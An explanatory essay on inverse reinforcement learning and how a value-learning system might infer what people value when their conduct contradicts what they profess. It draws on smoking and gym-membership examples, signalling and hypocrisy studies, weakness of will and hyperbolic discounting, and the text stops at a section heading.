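# Inferring values from people who fail to live by them

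## What a learner faces when people do not do what they say they value

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. It searches for the numerical score that would explain the behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a score and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take their definition from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who posed the problem in 1998 as finding what an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour, measurements of what it perceives and a model of its environment. Economists had already been studying nearly the same problem, which they called dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and name Google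 Maps as the largest published use of IRL they know of. It used 110 million recorded trips to model how travellers trade traffic against distance, hills, safety and scenery.

A driver's route is probably a fair guide to what the driver likes in a route. Much other conduct is a poorer guide to what people value, because they act against the values they profess, sincerely or not. In the standard example, from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016), someone smokes every day but wishes to quit and regards each cigarette as a mistake. Evans and colleagues point out that a model fitted to this person's behavior could predict the next cigarette very well and still fail to identify what the person values.

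There are a great many such smokers. VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues (2024), in *Adult Smoking Cessation*, used a national household survey to estimate that 67.7% of the 28.8 million American adults who smoked in 2022 wanted to stop. About half (53.3%) had tried within the past year, and 8.8% had recently managed it. Nayak, Pechacek and colleagues (2017), in *Regretting Ever Starting to Smoke*, asked 1,331 smokers whether they would start again if they had it to do over. No, said 71.5%; only about 8% said yes, and the rest did not know. (Regret at having started is a slightly different thing from regret at tonight's cigarette, but the two presumably travel together.)

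Predicting what people will do is not enough to help them live by their values. A shopping assistant that perfectly predicted the behavior of a smoker who wants to quit would deliver a fresh packet to his door each morning. In an essay on what he calls the easy goal inference problem, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that a perfectly accurate model of a person only allows a machine to mimic that person. To do better than the person, the machine needs an account of which parts of the person's behavior are mistakes.

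### States, policies, rewards and planners

IRL researchers call the person or system whose behaviour the learner observes the *demonstrator*. A *state* s is a situation, such as sitting after dinner with a packet of cigarettes on the table, three hours after the last one. An *action* a is something the demonstrator can do in that state, such as lighting up or leaving the packet alone. Each action leads to a new state, which may depend partly on chance. A *policy* π is the rule for what the demonstrator does in each state, and a *reward function* R gives states or actions numerical scores that represent what the demonstrator values. Since actions have later consequences, a sensible demonstrator would compare them by expected utility, EU(a), which is the immediate reward plus the expected future reward.

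Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the term *planner*, p, for the function that turns a person's reward function R into their policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner includes all of the person's good sense, as well as their biases, forgetfulness and impatience. The learner observes π, or samples of it, but not p or R.

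Even with a perfectly rational planner this would leave work to do. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, the paper that in 2000 gave the field its first algorithms, assumed optimal behaviour and still found that a large set of reward functions fits any given policy. Ramachandran and Amir therefore asked for a probability distribution over reward functions in place of a single answer, and got it from Bayes' theorem:

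P(R | actions) ∝ P(actions | R) · P(R)

The last term, the prior, is how plausible each reward function was before the learner saw any evidence. The middle term, the likelihood, is how probable the observed actions would be if R were the true reward function. Multiplying them, and rescaling so that the results sum to one, gives the posterior, which is how plausible each reward function is after the learner has seen the actions. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still computes the same posterior, with newer methods. The likelihood depends on the planner, because nobody can estimate how likely a man who values his health is to smoke a cigarette without some view of how well he acts on his values.

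The reward function R scores states and actions, whereas people profess values such as health or fairness. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that learned rewards generally have no explicit link to particular human values. A learner can therefore have the right scores for smoking and abstaining without having connected them to health.

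### The noisily rational demonstrator

The usual view of how people act on their values is that they do so with some random slippage. A *noisily rational* demonstrator (also called Boltzmann-rational) chooses each action with a probability that grows with its expected utility:

P(a) ∝ exp(α · EU(a))

The parameter α is never negative. When α is zero, the demonstrator picks at random, and as α grows, the choices approach perfect maximisation. At values in between, the demonstrator makes mistakes, but they become rare as the stakes rise. Rawat and Rust show that economists reach the same formula by assuming that the person always chooses the best action, and that the choices look random only because the observer cannot see all of the circumstances.

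Suppose a man can smoke or abstain on each of ten evenings. He professes to prefer abstaining, and he smokes on eight. Under the rule, the odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their expected utility:

ln [P(smoke) / P(abstain)] = α · [EU(smoke) − EU(abstain)]

The observed odds are 8 to 2, or 4, and ln 4 is about 1.39. With α = 1, smoking is therefore worth 1.39 units more to him than abstaining; with α = 10, it is worth 0.139 more. No permitted value of α makes the difference negative, so a learner that uses this rule must conclude that he prefers to smoke. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the general result that if the learner misjudges how random the demonstrator is, it recovers the same reward function on a different scale.

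A smoker's behaviour can quickly outweigh a prior based on his word that he would rather abstain. Suppose the learner considers only two reward functions, one that values smoking 1.39 more than abstaining and one that values it 1.39 less, and starts with odds of 100 to 1 for abstaining because of what he says. Each evening he smokes multiplies the odds in favour of smoking by 4, and each evening he abstains divides them by 4. If he smokes on eight evenings out of ten, the odds shift by a factor of 4⁶, or 4,096, and the learner ends at about 41 to 1 that he prefers to smoke. After another ten evenings like these, the odds are roughly 168,000 to 1.

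This learner correctly forecasts that he will smoke on 80% of evenings. But abstaining could really be worth 1.39 more to him than smoking, with a craving at the moment of choice adding 2.77 to the pull of the cigarette without adding anything to what he values. The net pull towards smoking would again be 1.39, and the forecast would again be 80%. His behaviour therefore fits both accounts equally well, although they differ on what he wants. Rawat and Rust note that one can always reproduce the observed behaviour perfectly by using the logarithm of each action's observed probability as its reward (here −0.22 for smoking and −1.61 for abstaining), but this need not be the true reward.

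The rule allows only for random errors. If the man's lapses were random, they would fall on both sides and average out over a longer record. But they all fall on the same side, so a longer record makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer. Armstrong and Mindermann say that repeated suboptimal actions "throw off the inference" when a learner assumes noisy rationality, and Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, likewise find that such models fail when people are systematically suboptimal. Ramachandran and Amir allowed for a fallible expert, but they explicitly assumed that the demonstrator is trying to maximise reward and that his policy stays the same over time. A man who gives up for a week in March and then relapses breaks the second assumption and arguably the first.

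### Why word and deed come apart

The learner may be right about the smoker, since the arithmetic does not show otherwise. Whether it is right depends on why the smoker says one thing and does another, and people have proposed at least five explanations.

The simplest explanation is insincerity. Smoking attracts blame, and it is easy to tell a doctor or an interviewer that one would like to stop. If so, the figure of 1.39 was correct, and the learner should treat the stated wish to stop as one more action, chosen for the approval it brings. Psychologists have produced a moral version of this gap between words and actions in experiments where subjects call a coin toss the fair way to divide two tasks, then take the better task for themselves.

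*Weakness of will* means acting against one's own judgment of what is best, or abandoning a resolution one had reason to keep. If that is the smoker's trouble, his words describe his reward function more or less correctly and the fault is in his planner. The learner has to widen its hypotheses so that it infers the failing and the reward together. Evans and colleagues did this by modelling a demonstrator with beliefs, utilities, a noise level and a discount parameter. The discount parameter allows for hyperbolic discounting, a tilt towards immediate rewards that leads people to drop their own plans. Such a learner could learn from behaviour that looks merely odd under the simple rule, such as a long walk home that avoids the tobacconist.

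The smoker may also be acting reasonably on false beliefs about what cigarettes do. Nayak and colleagues cite earlier research in which smokers underestimated their personal risk, and most of their own respondents had started without giving it much thought. As an invented example with α = 1, suppose he values the pleasure of a cigarette at 2.39 and believes the harm is 1, so smoking seems better by 1.39. If the harm is really 4, given how much he dislikes illness, then abstaining is better by 1.61 according to his own values. A learner that models his beliefs can detect this mistake, and the useful next step is to tell him about it.

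Inattention causes a similar problem. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives the demonstrator a separate α (written β there) for each feature of a task, which measures how much care the person gives that feature. When α is close to zero, any weight on the feature explains the behaviour equally well, so the learner does better to ask for more demonstrations than to assume the person doesn't value the feature. A choice that looks like a lapse may also have had a good reason that nobody wrote down. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) studies records, including intensive-care data, that may lack something the original decision-maker could see.

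Lack of skill is easy to overlook because a log of behaviour tends to mix up what a person chose with what resulted. If the man tries to abstain on all ten evenings and fails on eight, his action each time was "try to abstain". The learner can infer from the failures how hard abstaining is for him, but not whether he wants to. VanFrank and colleagues report that only 38.3% of those who had tried to quit used counselling or medication, although both raise the chance of success. Under this explanation, a learner would give weight to the man's attempts, any improvement over time, and his own opinion of which attempts went better. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a demonstrator who is still learning to act well, and notes that the earlier models of human error it reviews all assume a fixed policy. How sharply this differs from weakness of will is debatable, since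 a person who cannot resist a craving may be someone who has not learned how to.

There may be no settled fact about what the smoker values, though all four explanations assume there is. *Evaluation Scale or Output Format* recounts the best-known evidence, in which the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people a 28-in-36 chance of $10 or a 3-in-36 chance of $100. Most people chose the likely $10, but when asked to price each bet, most priced the long shot higher, so the two methods of asking yielded contradictory preferences. Welfare economics, according to *Debiasing or regularisation?*, had long assumed that preferences are complete, consistent, independent of context and revealed in choice, and findings of this kind undermined that assumption. *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options* acknowledges that it is still disputed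 whether people have fixed preferences or construct them on the spot. If the smoker's values are like the bets, then 1.39 correctly describes what he values in the evening, and his wish to quit correctly describes what he values in the morning. A learner could keep both or ask him to decide between them, but it could not discover which was the real one.

Real smokers are no doubt mixtures. The same man can exaggerate his wish to quit, underrate the risk and crave the cigarette anyway.

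### Where the views part

Each of these explanations has defenders, and the technical methods for learning values differ largely depending on which explanation their designers had in mind. The disagreements are about a few questions.

- How much is a profession worth as evidence about values, when it is cheap to make and the conduct points the other way? Does adding what people say to the record of what they do improve a learner's guesses, or mostly add flattery?
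- Does weakness leave traces in behaviour that indifference does not? If a weak-willed man and an indifferent man act alike in every situation, no quantity of observation will separate them.
- Where does the learner's account of human error come from? Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour alone cannot supply it, and that every learner needs some *normative assumption*, a premise about what counts as a value or an error. Others hope to get by with mild assumptions and richer data.
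- If the learner must assume something, do people agree closely enough about how to read someone who fails for their shared judgment to serve?
- How bad is it to pick the wrong explanation? Treating a weak-willed smoker as a contented one does a different sort of damage from the reverse.
- Must either the creed or the conduct be the true value, or could it be something that the person has yet to work out?

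## The view that conduct shows the values and professions are signals

A man who smokes on eight evenings out of ten and says he would rather not gives a learner two kinds of evidence about what he values. Smoking costs him money and, as he knows, harms his health, whereas telling his doctor that he wants to stop takes a few seconds and earns him some approval. If what people do shows what they value and what they say mostly serves to make them look good, then the noisily rational learner was right to conclude that he prefers to smoke.

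### Revealed preference

Economists have worked with a version of this idea since 1938, when Paul Samuelson, in *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour*, proposed to build the theory of demand from observed purchases, without the notion of utility. (The name "revealed preference" came ten years later.) Suppose a shopper buys a bundle of goods x when she could have afforded a different bundle, y. Her purchase reveals x as preferred to y. Samuelson asked only that her purchases not contradict one another: if she ever buys y, it must be on an occasion when x costs more than she is spending. With p for the prices on the day she bought x, and q for the prices on the day she bought y:

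p · y ≤ p · x implies q · x > q · y

Every term is a price or a quantity, so an observer can check the condition from her receipts.

Here, "preferred" means only that the shopper bought one thing when she could have afforded the other. She may have acted on pleasure, habit or a craving, and the condition does not imply that the purchase was good for her or that she would stand by it. Inferring her welfare from her purchases requires a further argument, usually that she knows her own circumstances better than an observer does.

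A learner that will act on its conclusions also needs that argument, which is a decent one. If the smoker doesn't want to quit and says he does only to placate his wife, a machine that hides his cigarettes is following her wishes against his, because of a remark he made only because it required nothing of him.

### Why professing a value earns trust

People can't see directly whether a stranger is honest, so they look for signs. *The application of Signalling Theory to health-related trust problems*, which takes herbal clinics in Ghana and Tanzania as its example, describes how dishonest "mimics" can display the same signs. A smile is a *pooling signal*, which honest and dishonest people produce equally easily, so it does little to distinguish them. A *semi-sorting signal* is harder for dishonest people to produce, so they produce it less often, and it is some evidence of honesty.

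*Cooperating to show that you care* gives an exact condition for a signal to be honest. A sender can help someone, at a cost c to himself and a benefit b to the other person, before the other decides whether to trust him. Without trust, each gets P. If the sender honours the trust, each gets R. If he betrays it, he gets T and the other gets S. V is how much the sender values a unit of the other person's payoff, written Vₜ for a trustworthy sender and Vᵤ for an untrustworthy one. Helping is an honest signal when

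Vₜ(b + R − P) + (R − P) > c > Vᵤ(b + S − P) + (T − P)

The left side is the most that a trustworthy sender would give up to win trust, and the right side is the most that a cheat would. Suppose, for example, that P = 0, R = 3, T = 5 and b = 2, and that a trustworthy sender cares about the other as much as himself (Vₜ = 1) while a cheat doesn't care at all (Vᵤ = 0). The condition becomes 8 > c > 5, so a trustworthy sender would give help that lowers his own payoff by 6, and a cheat would not. Declaring good intentions lowers the sender's payoff by roughly nothing, so a cheat can do it as easily as anyone.

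People still earn trust by what they say, especially when they condemn others. The psychologists Jillian Jordan, Roseanna Sommers, Paul Bloom and David Rand tested this in the five studies of *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), which the Association for Psychological Science summarises in *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*. They gave 619 people online four stories, about doping on a track team, cheating in a chemistry exam, missing a deadline on a team project and infidelity in a hiking club. In some versions the main character condemned the wrongdoing, and in others somebody else did. Some versions also described how the main character behaved. Readers rated how trustworthy and likeable the main character was, and how likely to commit the same wrong.

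Condemnation improved the ratings only when readers didn't know about the character's own conduct. They took what he said as evidence of how he behaved and stopped relying on it once they knew how he behaved, as the view recommends. In another study, condemning a misdeed did more for a character's reputation than directly stating that he didn't commit it.

Readers also thought worse of someone who illegally downloaded music if that person had condemned the practice than if they had flatly denied doing it. Jordan and colleagues conclude that people dislike hypocrites for falsely signalling virtue. Because the readers were judging invented characters, these results show what listeners infer from a profession. Studies of people who praise fairness and have a chance to cheat in private are a better test of whether that inference is correct.

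### What a profession is worth as evidence

Suppose half of a population holds some value. Of those who hold it, 90% profess it, and so do 60% of those who don't, because it sounds good. By Bayes' theorem,

P(holds it | professes it) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.6

The profession raises the learner's probability that the person holds the value from 0.5 to 0.6. If only 10% of non-holders professed the value, the probability would rise to 0.9. In the first population, silence is stronger evidence than profession, because it lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.2.

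A profession from the first population multiplies the odds that the smoker prefers to abstain by 1.5. Under the two reward functions considered earlier, each evening he smokes divides those odds by 4. If the learner starts from even odds, one such profession and one evening of smoking therefore leave it at 8 to 3 that he prefers smoking. A profession from the second population multiplies the odds that he prefers to abstain by 9, and outweighing it takes two evenings of smoking.

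It would not help much to ask him again. A learner that counted ten repetitions as ten independent observations would multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, but whatever makes him say it on Monday probably makes him say it on Tuesday. (The same caution applies to the evenings, if one craving lies behind all of them.)

The two populations differ in the expected penalty for a false profession. Under the noisily rational rule with α = 1, professing is worth 0.41 more than keeping quiet to a non-holder who professes 60% of the time, and 2.20 less to one who professes 10% of the time. To lower the rate from 60% to 10%, the expected penalty has to rise by about 2.6. If only one false profession in ten is exposed, the penalty for exposure has to be 26, on the scale where an evening's cigarette was worth 1.39. *The function of hypocrisy norms* argues that objections to hypocrisy deter false professions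 in this way, which keeps moral talk reliable enough for a society to use.

But if heavy penalties also fall on people who sincerely hold a value and sometimes fail to live up to it, some of those people will keep quiet. Suppose only 30% of holders now profess the value, along with 10% of non-holders. A profession then raises the probability that someone holds the value to only 0.75, instead of 0.9, and silence is no longer much evidence either way.

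People seem to discount professions that others could fake. In the experiment in *Unequal treatment toward copartisans versus non-copartisans is reduced*, participants were more generous to partners who signalled support for the same political party, as long as the partners could neither lie about their party nor withhold it. When partners could lie, participants were on the whole equally generous to both sides. They were least generous to partners who claimed to support the same party but whom they did not believe.

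Listeners can also make false professions more common. In six studies with 3,545 people, Huppert, Herzog and colleagues (*On Being Honest About Dishonesty*, 2023) found that someone who says lying is sometimes okay, and acts accordingly, can be judged more harshly than a hypocrite who says it is never okay. They think this helps explain why hypocrisy is so common. A learner that hears "lying is always wrong" should probably take it as evidence of some disapproval of lying, and ignore the "always".

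### People who admit the failing

The smoker smokes openly and says he wishes he didn't, so he is what Jordan and colleagues call an "honest hypocrite", someone who condemns a behaviour and admits to it. Participants judged honest hypocrites no worse than people who did the same thing and said nothing about it. The admission helped only if it cancelled the false signal. Participants did not forgive someone who condemned one misdeed while secretly committing it, then confessed to a different and equally serious one. In *The Real Problem With Hypocrisy*, published in The New York Times, members of the same team wrote that people object to the misleading implication, not to weakness of character.

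*Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness* describes a similar result with money at stake. Some participants chose whether to divide a sum generously or meanly. Others then decided whether to trust them with money, after learning what the divider had chosen, hearing the divider's own account of it, or getting no information. The paper found no significant difference in trust between people who admitted to being mean and people who said nothing (p = 0.53).

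Owning up seems to gain the smoker little trust, which is a problem for the idea that his words are advertising. But he may gain something else. Effron, O'Connor and colleagues (2018), in *From inconsistency to hypocrisy*, observe that a smoker who preaches against tobacco but is too addicted to quit can strike people as weak-willed rather than hypocritical. If people blame weakness less than indifference, an indifferent smoker can benefit from saying "I wish I could stop", which takes little effort to say.

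### Undeserved moral benefits

Effron and colleagues think that false signalling is only part of what people object to in hypocrites. On their account, people who notice a gap between someone's words and deeds condemn him if they conclude that he has claimed a moral benefit he did not earn, such as looking virtuous to others, feeling virtuous, or having the right to tell other people what to do. They cite a finding by Alicke, Gordon and Rose that 75% of students called a tattooed parent hypocritical for forbidding her daughter a tattoo. Few would doubt that the parent meant it, so a learner that took accusations of hypocrisy as evidence of insincerity would misjudge her.

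Separating the two accounts requires a case where nobody receives a false signal. O'Connor, Effron and Lucas (2020) constructed several such cases in *Moral cleansing as hypocrisy*, which reports seven experiments with 3,468 people. The typical character works for a harmful business and secretly does good. For example, he helps tobacco companies sell cigarettes and gives anonymously to charity. If anything, his public image is worse than he deserves. Participants still rated him as more hypocritical when his donations fought the harm his work caused than when they went to an unrelated cause. In one experiment, which used twenty different stories, the ratings were 3.76 and 3.23 on a seven-point scale. The analysis included only participants who understood that nobody else knew of the donations.

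Both figures are below the midpoint of the scale, so on balance people did not call this man a hypocrite. The last experiment, in which the head of a company that sells addictive painkillers secretly gives to an art museum, produced stronger judgements. Participants rated the executive at 5.33 for hypocrisy when the gift relieved his guilt, 4.48 when he went on feeling guilty, and 4.76 when the story did not mention guilt. His actions and what other people could see of them were the same in all three versions. The false-signalling account does not predict the difference, unless we stretch it to cover signals people send to themselves.

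If people profess values partly to feel better about themselves, removing the audience will not make their professions honest. Someone who says in an anonymous survey that he wants to stop smoking may be reassuring himself. O'Connor and colleagues measured observers' suspicions rather than donors' feelings, but they cite earlier research in which people gave anonymously to feel generous.

The same suspicion applies to deeds. On this view, a secret donation is the best kind of evidence because it is costly and has no audience. Yet observers still wanted to know whether the man cared about smokers or about easing his conscience. The learner would also have to determine this before including "fighting addiction" in his reward function.

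### Where a profession is part of the job

People judge false professions more harshly in some countries than in others. Effron, Markus and colleagues (2018), in *Hypocrisy and culture*, gave 88 Americans and 65 Indians stories about employees who had sped, plagiarised or used cocaine. Participants rated each employee, learned that he or she had preached against the same misdeed at work, and rated again. On a six-point scale, the Americans' condemnation rose from 4.29 to 4.82, while the Indians' fell from 4.69 to 4.31. Among students in three countries, preaching increased condemnation by 1.36 standard deviations in the United States, 0.83 in Japan and 0.61 in Indonesia.

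A further experiment, with 378 participants, found no significant difference between Americans and Indians in how much the preaching added to condemnation. The Americans did attribute the preaching to more selfish motives (0.78 against 0.39, on a scale from −3 to +3). Effron and colleagues suggest that asking people to explain the preaching before they judged it may have narrowed the gap in condemnation. They trace the cultural difference to ideas of the self. People who think of the self as a fixed inner core see a public stance that differs from private conduct as a pretence, whereas people who define the self by its roles and relationships can see the same stance as considerate.

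Another, plainer reading is that statements people have to make don't signal their values. The speeding employee had worked on a safe-driving campaign because his boss asked him to, and the state curriculum required the cocaine-using teacher to warn pupils about drugs. If everyone in a job has to profess a value, the profession is no evidence of who holds it. A reader who thinks of it that way has no false signal to resent. So a learner needs a separate estimate, for each value, role and place, of how often people who don't hold the value profess it.

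A learner may also have to work out whether someone professed anything. *From inconsistency to hypocrisy* describes an experiment by Friedman and colleagues in which a manager asks an employee in public for some data by a certain date. The employee hesitates, looks around at the others present, agrees, and then does not deliver. Americans saw a bigger gap between word and deed than Indians and Taiwanese did. One explanation is that the Americans were less attuned to the employee's reluctance. A learner working from a transcript would see that he agreed but not that he hesitated.

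### Quitting is conduct too

On this view, a learner should infer values from what people do, and smokers do more than smoke. Many try to quit, and some buy nicotine patches to help. Some people even pay to put a temptation out of their own reach. Regret is only talk when a smoker expresses it to an interviewer, but it becomes conduct when it makes him throw away a packet with ten cigarettes left in it.

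These acts pass the test that the smoker's words failed. They require sacrifice, people often do them in private, and someone who only wanted his doctor's approval could get it with less sacrifice. Some attempts to quit are no doubt for show, as a defender of the view could reply. But it is hard to see why private conduct that requires sacrifice should count as evidence of a person's values when it points towards smoking but not when it points towards abstaining.

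Samuelson's condition has the same problem. Suppose cigarettes and patches cost the same, and the man buys patches on Monday morning and cigarettes on Friday night. He could have afforded the other each time, so his purchases contradict each other and reveal no single preference. An economist can remove the contradiction by treating cigarettes on Friday night and cigarettes on Monday morning as different goods. His purchases are then consistent, but the learner has inferred one preference for Monday and another for Friday, and still has to decide which of them to help him satisfy.

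Before the learner can weigh a smoker's cigarette purchases against his purchases of nicotine patches, it needs a model of how he comes to make each of them. His craving pushes him to buy cigarettes, and he buys patches in spite of it. If the learner only counted purchases, it would conclude that he values smoking more than quitting, since he buys far more cigarettes than patches.

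## The view that the gap is weakness of will and can be modelled

The man who buys nicotine patches on Monday morning and cigarettes on Friday night lapses when a cigarette is within reach. If his lapses are that regular, a learner can include the pattern in its model of how he plans, estimate how much the nearby cigarette contributed to Friday's purchase, and use the rest to infer what he values.

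### What the weakness consists in

Some philosophers have denied that weakness of will exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008), R. M. Hare held that people always do what they think they ought to do if they are able to, so the surest way to learn someone's moral principles is to study their choices. This is close to revealed preference applied to morals. On Hare's account, a smoker who says he ought to stop but carries on is either unable to stop or only reporting what other people think he ought to do.

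Donald Davidson, writing in 1970, was certain that people do act freely and knowingly against their own judgment. He defined this as intentionally doing one thing while believing that one could do another and judging that the other would be better, all things considered. But two plausible principles seem to rule this out. The first is that if people judge one action to be better than another, they want to do it more. The second is that when people act intentionally, they do what they want more.

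Davidson's solution depends on the phrase "all things considered". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a judgment of this kind to that of a detective who says the evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard but has not yet concluded that Mustard did it. Similarly, a smoker can hold that his reasons taken together favour abstaining without concluding that abstaining is better, and only that conclusion would have to move him to abstain. Many philosophers think this account allows too few cases of weakness of will. Michael Bratman described Sam, who is deep into a bottle of wine the night before an early start and says outright that it would be best to abstain. Davidson's account rules Sam out, even though he seems perfectly possible.

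Richard Holton thinks weakness of will is a readiness to abandon one's resolutions, not action against one's judgment. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (2003), he describes a resolution as an intention formed to defeat desires one expects to have later. He imagines a man who accepts every argument against eating meat but cheerfully says he has never intended to give it up. This man acts against his judgment, but people would hardly call him weak-willed. They would say it of someone who keeps vowing to give up meat and keeps giving in and eating it. Ordinary usage may be less tidy than either account. *What in the world is weakness of will?*, a later experimental study that Holton co-wrote, concludes that people apply a loose cluster of criteria.

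Holton's smoker would rather give up soon than not at all. But just before each cigarette he would rather smoke it than resist it, because one more will do little harm. If he always acts on his strongest desire, he will keep putting off giving up until after the next cigarette. Holton connects this pattern with the work of the psychiatrist George Ainslie, who explains it by the way people discount the future.

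### Preferences that reverse

Ainslie argues that people discount *hyperbolically*, weighting a reward at delay d by 1/(1 + kd), where a larger k means more impatience. Suppose someone with k = 1 per day can have $100 today or $110 tomorrow. He compares 100 with 110/2, or 55, and takes the $100. If the same two payments are 30 and 31 days away, he compares 100/31 with 110/32, or 3.23 with 3.44, and prefers to wait. His preference switches nine days before the first payment, although he has learned nothing new.

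Someone who discounts exponentially, weighting a reward at delay t by γᵗ, never switches, because each extra day's wait multiplies the reward's value by the same γ. For the hyperbolic discounter, an extra day multiplies the value by 1/2 if the day is tomorrow and by 31/32 if it is a month off. Exponential discounting is the only consistent kind. Skalse and Abate (2025) trace this result to the economist Robert Strotz in 1955, in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*.

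Many economists use a simpler formula, which David Laibson made popular in 1997. It multiplies everything later than the present by an extra factor β, on top of a steady discount δ for each period, so the weights are 1, βδ, βδ² and so on. With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, suppose a cigarette gives the smoker 5.39 of immediate pleasure and causes 8 of later harm. On Friday night, smoking is worth 5.39 − 4 = 1.39, so with α = 1 he smokes on 80% of evenings, as he did under the simple noisily rational rule. On Monday, both the pleasure and the harm of Friday's cigarette lie in the future, so β halves both and smoking is worth about −1.3. If he could decide on Monday, he would rule out Friday's cigarette 79% of the time, which a learner that watched only his evenings would miss.

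A reversal does not prove that either formula is right. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) shows that reversals can also occur when a person's discount rate varies at random.

### What discounting leaves out

A discount curve describes Holton's smoker well, since his preference changes when a cigarette is near. It fits Davidson's definition less easily, because a hyperbolic discounter who lights up is doing what his discounted utilities rank highest at that moment, and nothing in the formula represents a judgment he is acting against. A modeller can add one by treating the undiscounted utilities as his judgment and the discounting as a distortion of what moves him. Alfred Mele, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, similarly holds that rewards that seem near can move people more than the value they place on them warrants.

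The curve does not represent resolutions either. The two meat-eaters could have the same utilities and the same k, even though only one has broken a vow. Holton believes that keeping a resolution takes willpower, which he defines as the effort of refusing to reopen the question. He points out that reformed alcoholics are far more likely to relapse when they are tired, anxious or depressed. A model with a fixed k would not capture this, or the results of Walter Mischel's experiments with children, which Holton also describes. A child could ring a bell at any time and get one cookie, or wait for an adult to come in and get two. Children who could see the cookies were far worse at waiting than children who could not, although both groups faced the same choice.

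Discounting also produces lapses only towards the nearer reward, which doesn't fit an example of Davidson's. A man is comfortable in bed and judges that he would do better to stay there, but he gets up to brush his teeth because he can't shake off the feeling that he ought to. Discounting may also be the wrong account of addiction, including smoking. The philosopher Edmund Henden argues that addicts often take drugs out of habit, and sometimes without enjoying them. If a cigarette gives no pleasure, the smoker has no reward to overvalue because it is near.

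### A gym membership

Discounting does explain a common way of failing to live by one's plans. In an example from Skalse and Abate, a man can buy a gym membership or go home. If he buys it, he can then exercise or go home, and if he exercises he later enjoys the benefits. Buying has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30, and going home 0. He discounts by d(t) = 1/(1 + t). From the counter, the plan to buy and exercise is worth

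−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = −1 − 8 + 10 = 1

so he prefers it to going home. Once he has the membership and is at the gym door, exercising is worth

−16 + 30/2 = −16 + 15 = −1

and he prefers to go home.

Skalse and Abate distinguish three policies he could use to deal with the conflict. Under a *resolute* policy, he sticks to the preferences he had at the counter, so he buys the membership and exercises. Under a *naive* policy, he assumes that he will carry out whatever plan looks best now, so he buys the membership and then goes home. Under a *sophisticated* policy, he foresees that he would not exercise, so he saves his money and goes straight home.

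The resolute policy is the closest of these to keeping a resolution in Holton's sense, although following it takes no effort. The agent must keep track of time, because the right action in a given state can depend on how long ago the agent made the plan. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning method that tracks time in this way and outperformed a time-inconsistent alternative.

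Suppose a learner watches the naive man buy the membership and go home, and assumes that he discounts consistently. Even if it knows his true rewards, it cannot find a γ that explains both actions. At the door, exercising is worth −16 + 30γ, which is negative only if γ is below about 0.53. But with γ that low, he would not have thought the membership worth buying.

The learner therefore has to change the rewards or attribute one of the actions to noise. If it changes the rewards, it will infer that he likes having a membership for its own sake and doesn't think exercise is worth the trouble. An assistant that acted on this inference would renew his membership every year and never mention the gym. Noise is also a poor explanation. With α = 1 and no discounting, exercising is worth 14 more than going home, so the probability that he goes home is about one in 1.2 million. With hyperbolic discounting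 and the same α, it is 73%.

The sophisticated man would mislead this learner too, because he never buys a membership and so looks like someone who doesn't care about exercise. If the gym offered a contract that forced him to exercise, his willingness to pay for it would show that he does care. When he is at the counter, buying and exercising is worth 1 to him, so he would pay up to 1 extra for the contract, while a man who didn't care about exercise would pay nothing. Economists have treated demand for such commitment devices as evidence that people foresee their own present bias, according to *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025).

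### Building the lapse into the planner

Evans and colleagues put all this into a planner that a learner can invert. They start with the noisily rational rule, and give the agent a delay d, which counts the steps between the moment of planning and the event the agent is thinking about. The expected utility of taking action a in state s at delay d is

EU(a; s, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(a′; s′, d + 1)]

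This is the usual sum of immediate and future reward, with a discount added. The second term is an average over the possible next states s′ and the agent's possible next actions a′. To compute it, the agent has to predict its own choice in the next state, then the choice after that, and so on until the end of the episode. It then chooses with probabilities

C(a; s, d) ∝ exp(α · EU(a; s, d))

When the agent really acts, d is zero, because what it is about to do is happening now.

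Naive and sophisticated agents differ only in how they predict a′. The naive agent draws it from C(a′; s′, d + 1), as if its future self will still measure delays from the present. The sophisticated agent draws it from C(a′; s′, 0), which is how it will actually choose when it reaches s′.

In the gym example, with k = 1 and no noise, the naive man at the counter evaluates exercising at delay 1, gets −8 + 10 = 2, and predicts that he will exercise. The sophisticated man evaluates the same choice at delay 0, gets −1, and predicts that he will go home, so he expects that buying a membership would lose him 1 and gain him nothing.

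The learner then runs this planner in reverse. It considers many possible agents, each with its own utilities, beliefs, k, α and type. The type specifies whether the agent discounts at all and, if so, whether it is naive or sophisticated. Evans and colleagues gave every component a uniform prior within fixed limits, divided the ranges into a grid, and used Bayes' theorem to compute the probability of each combination.

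Joint inference matters because the components trade off against each other. For example, the same record of smoking can fit a higher value for abstaining if k is also higher. If the learner concludes that a smoker would rather not smoke, it does so from his conduct alone, because the calculation doesn't include anything he says.

### The walk past the doughnut shop

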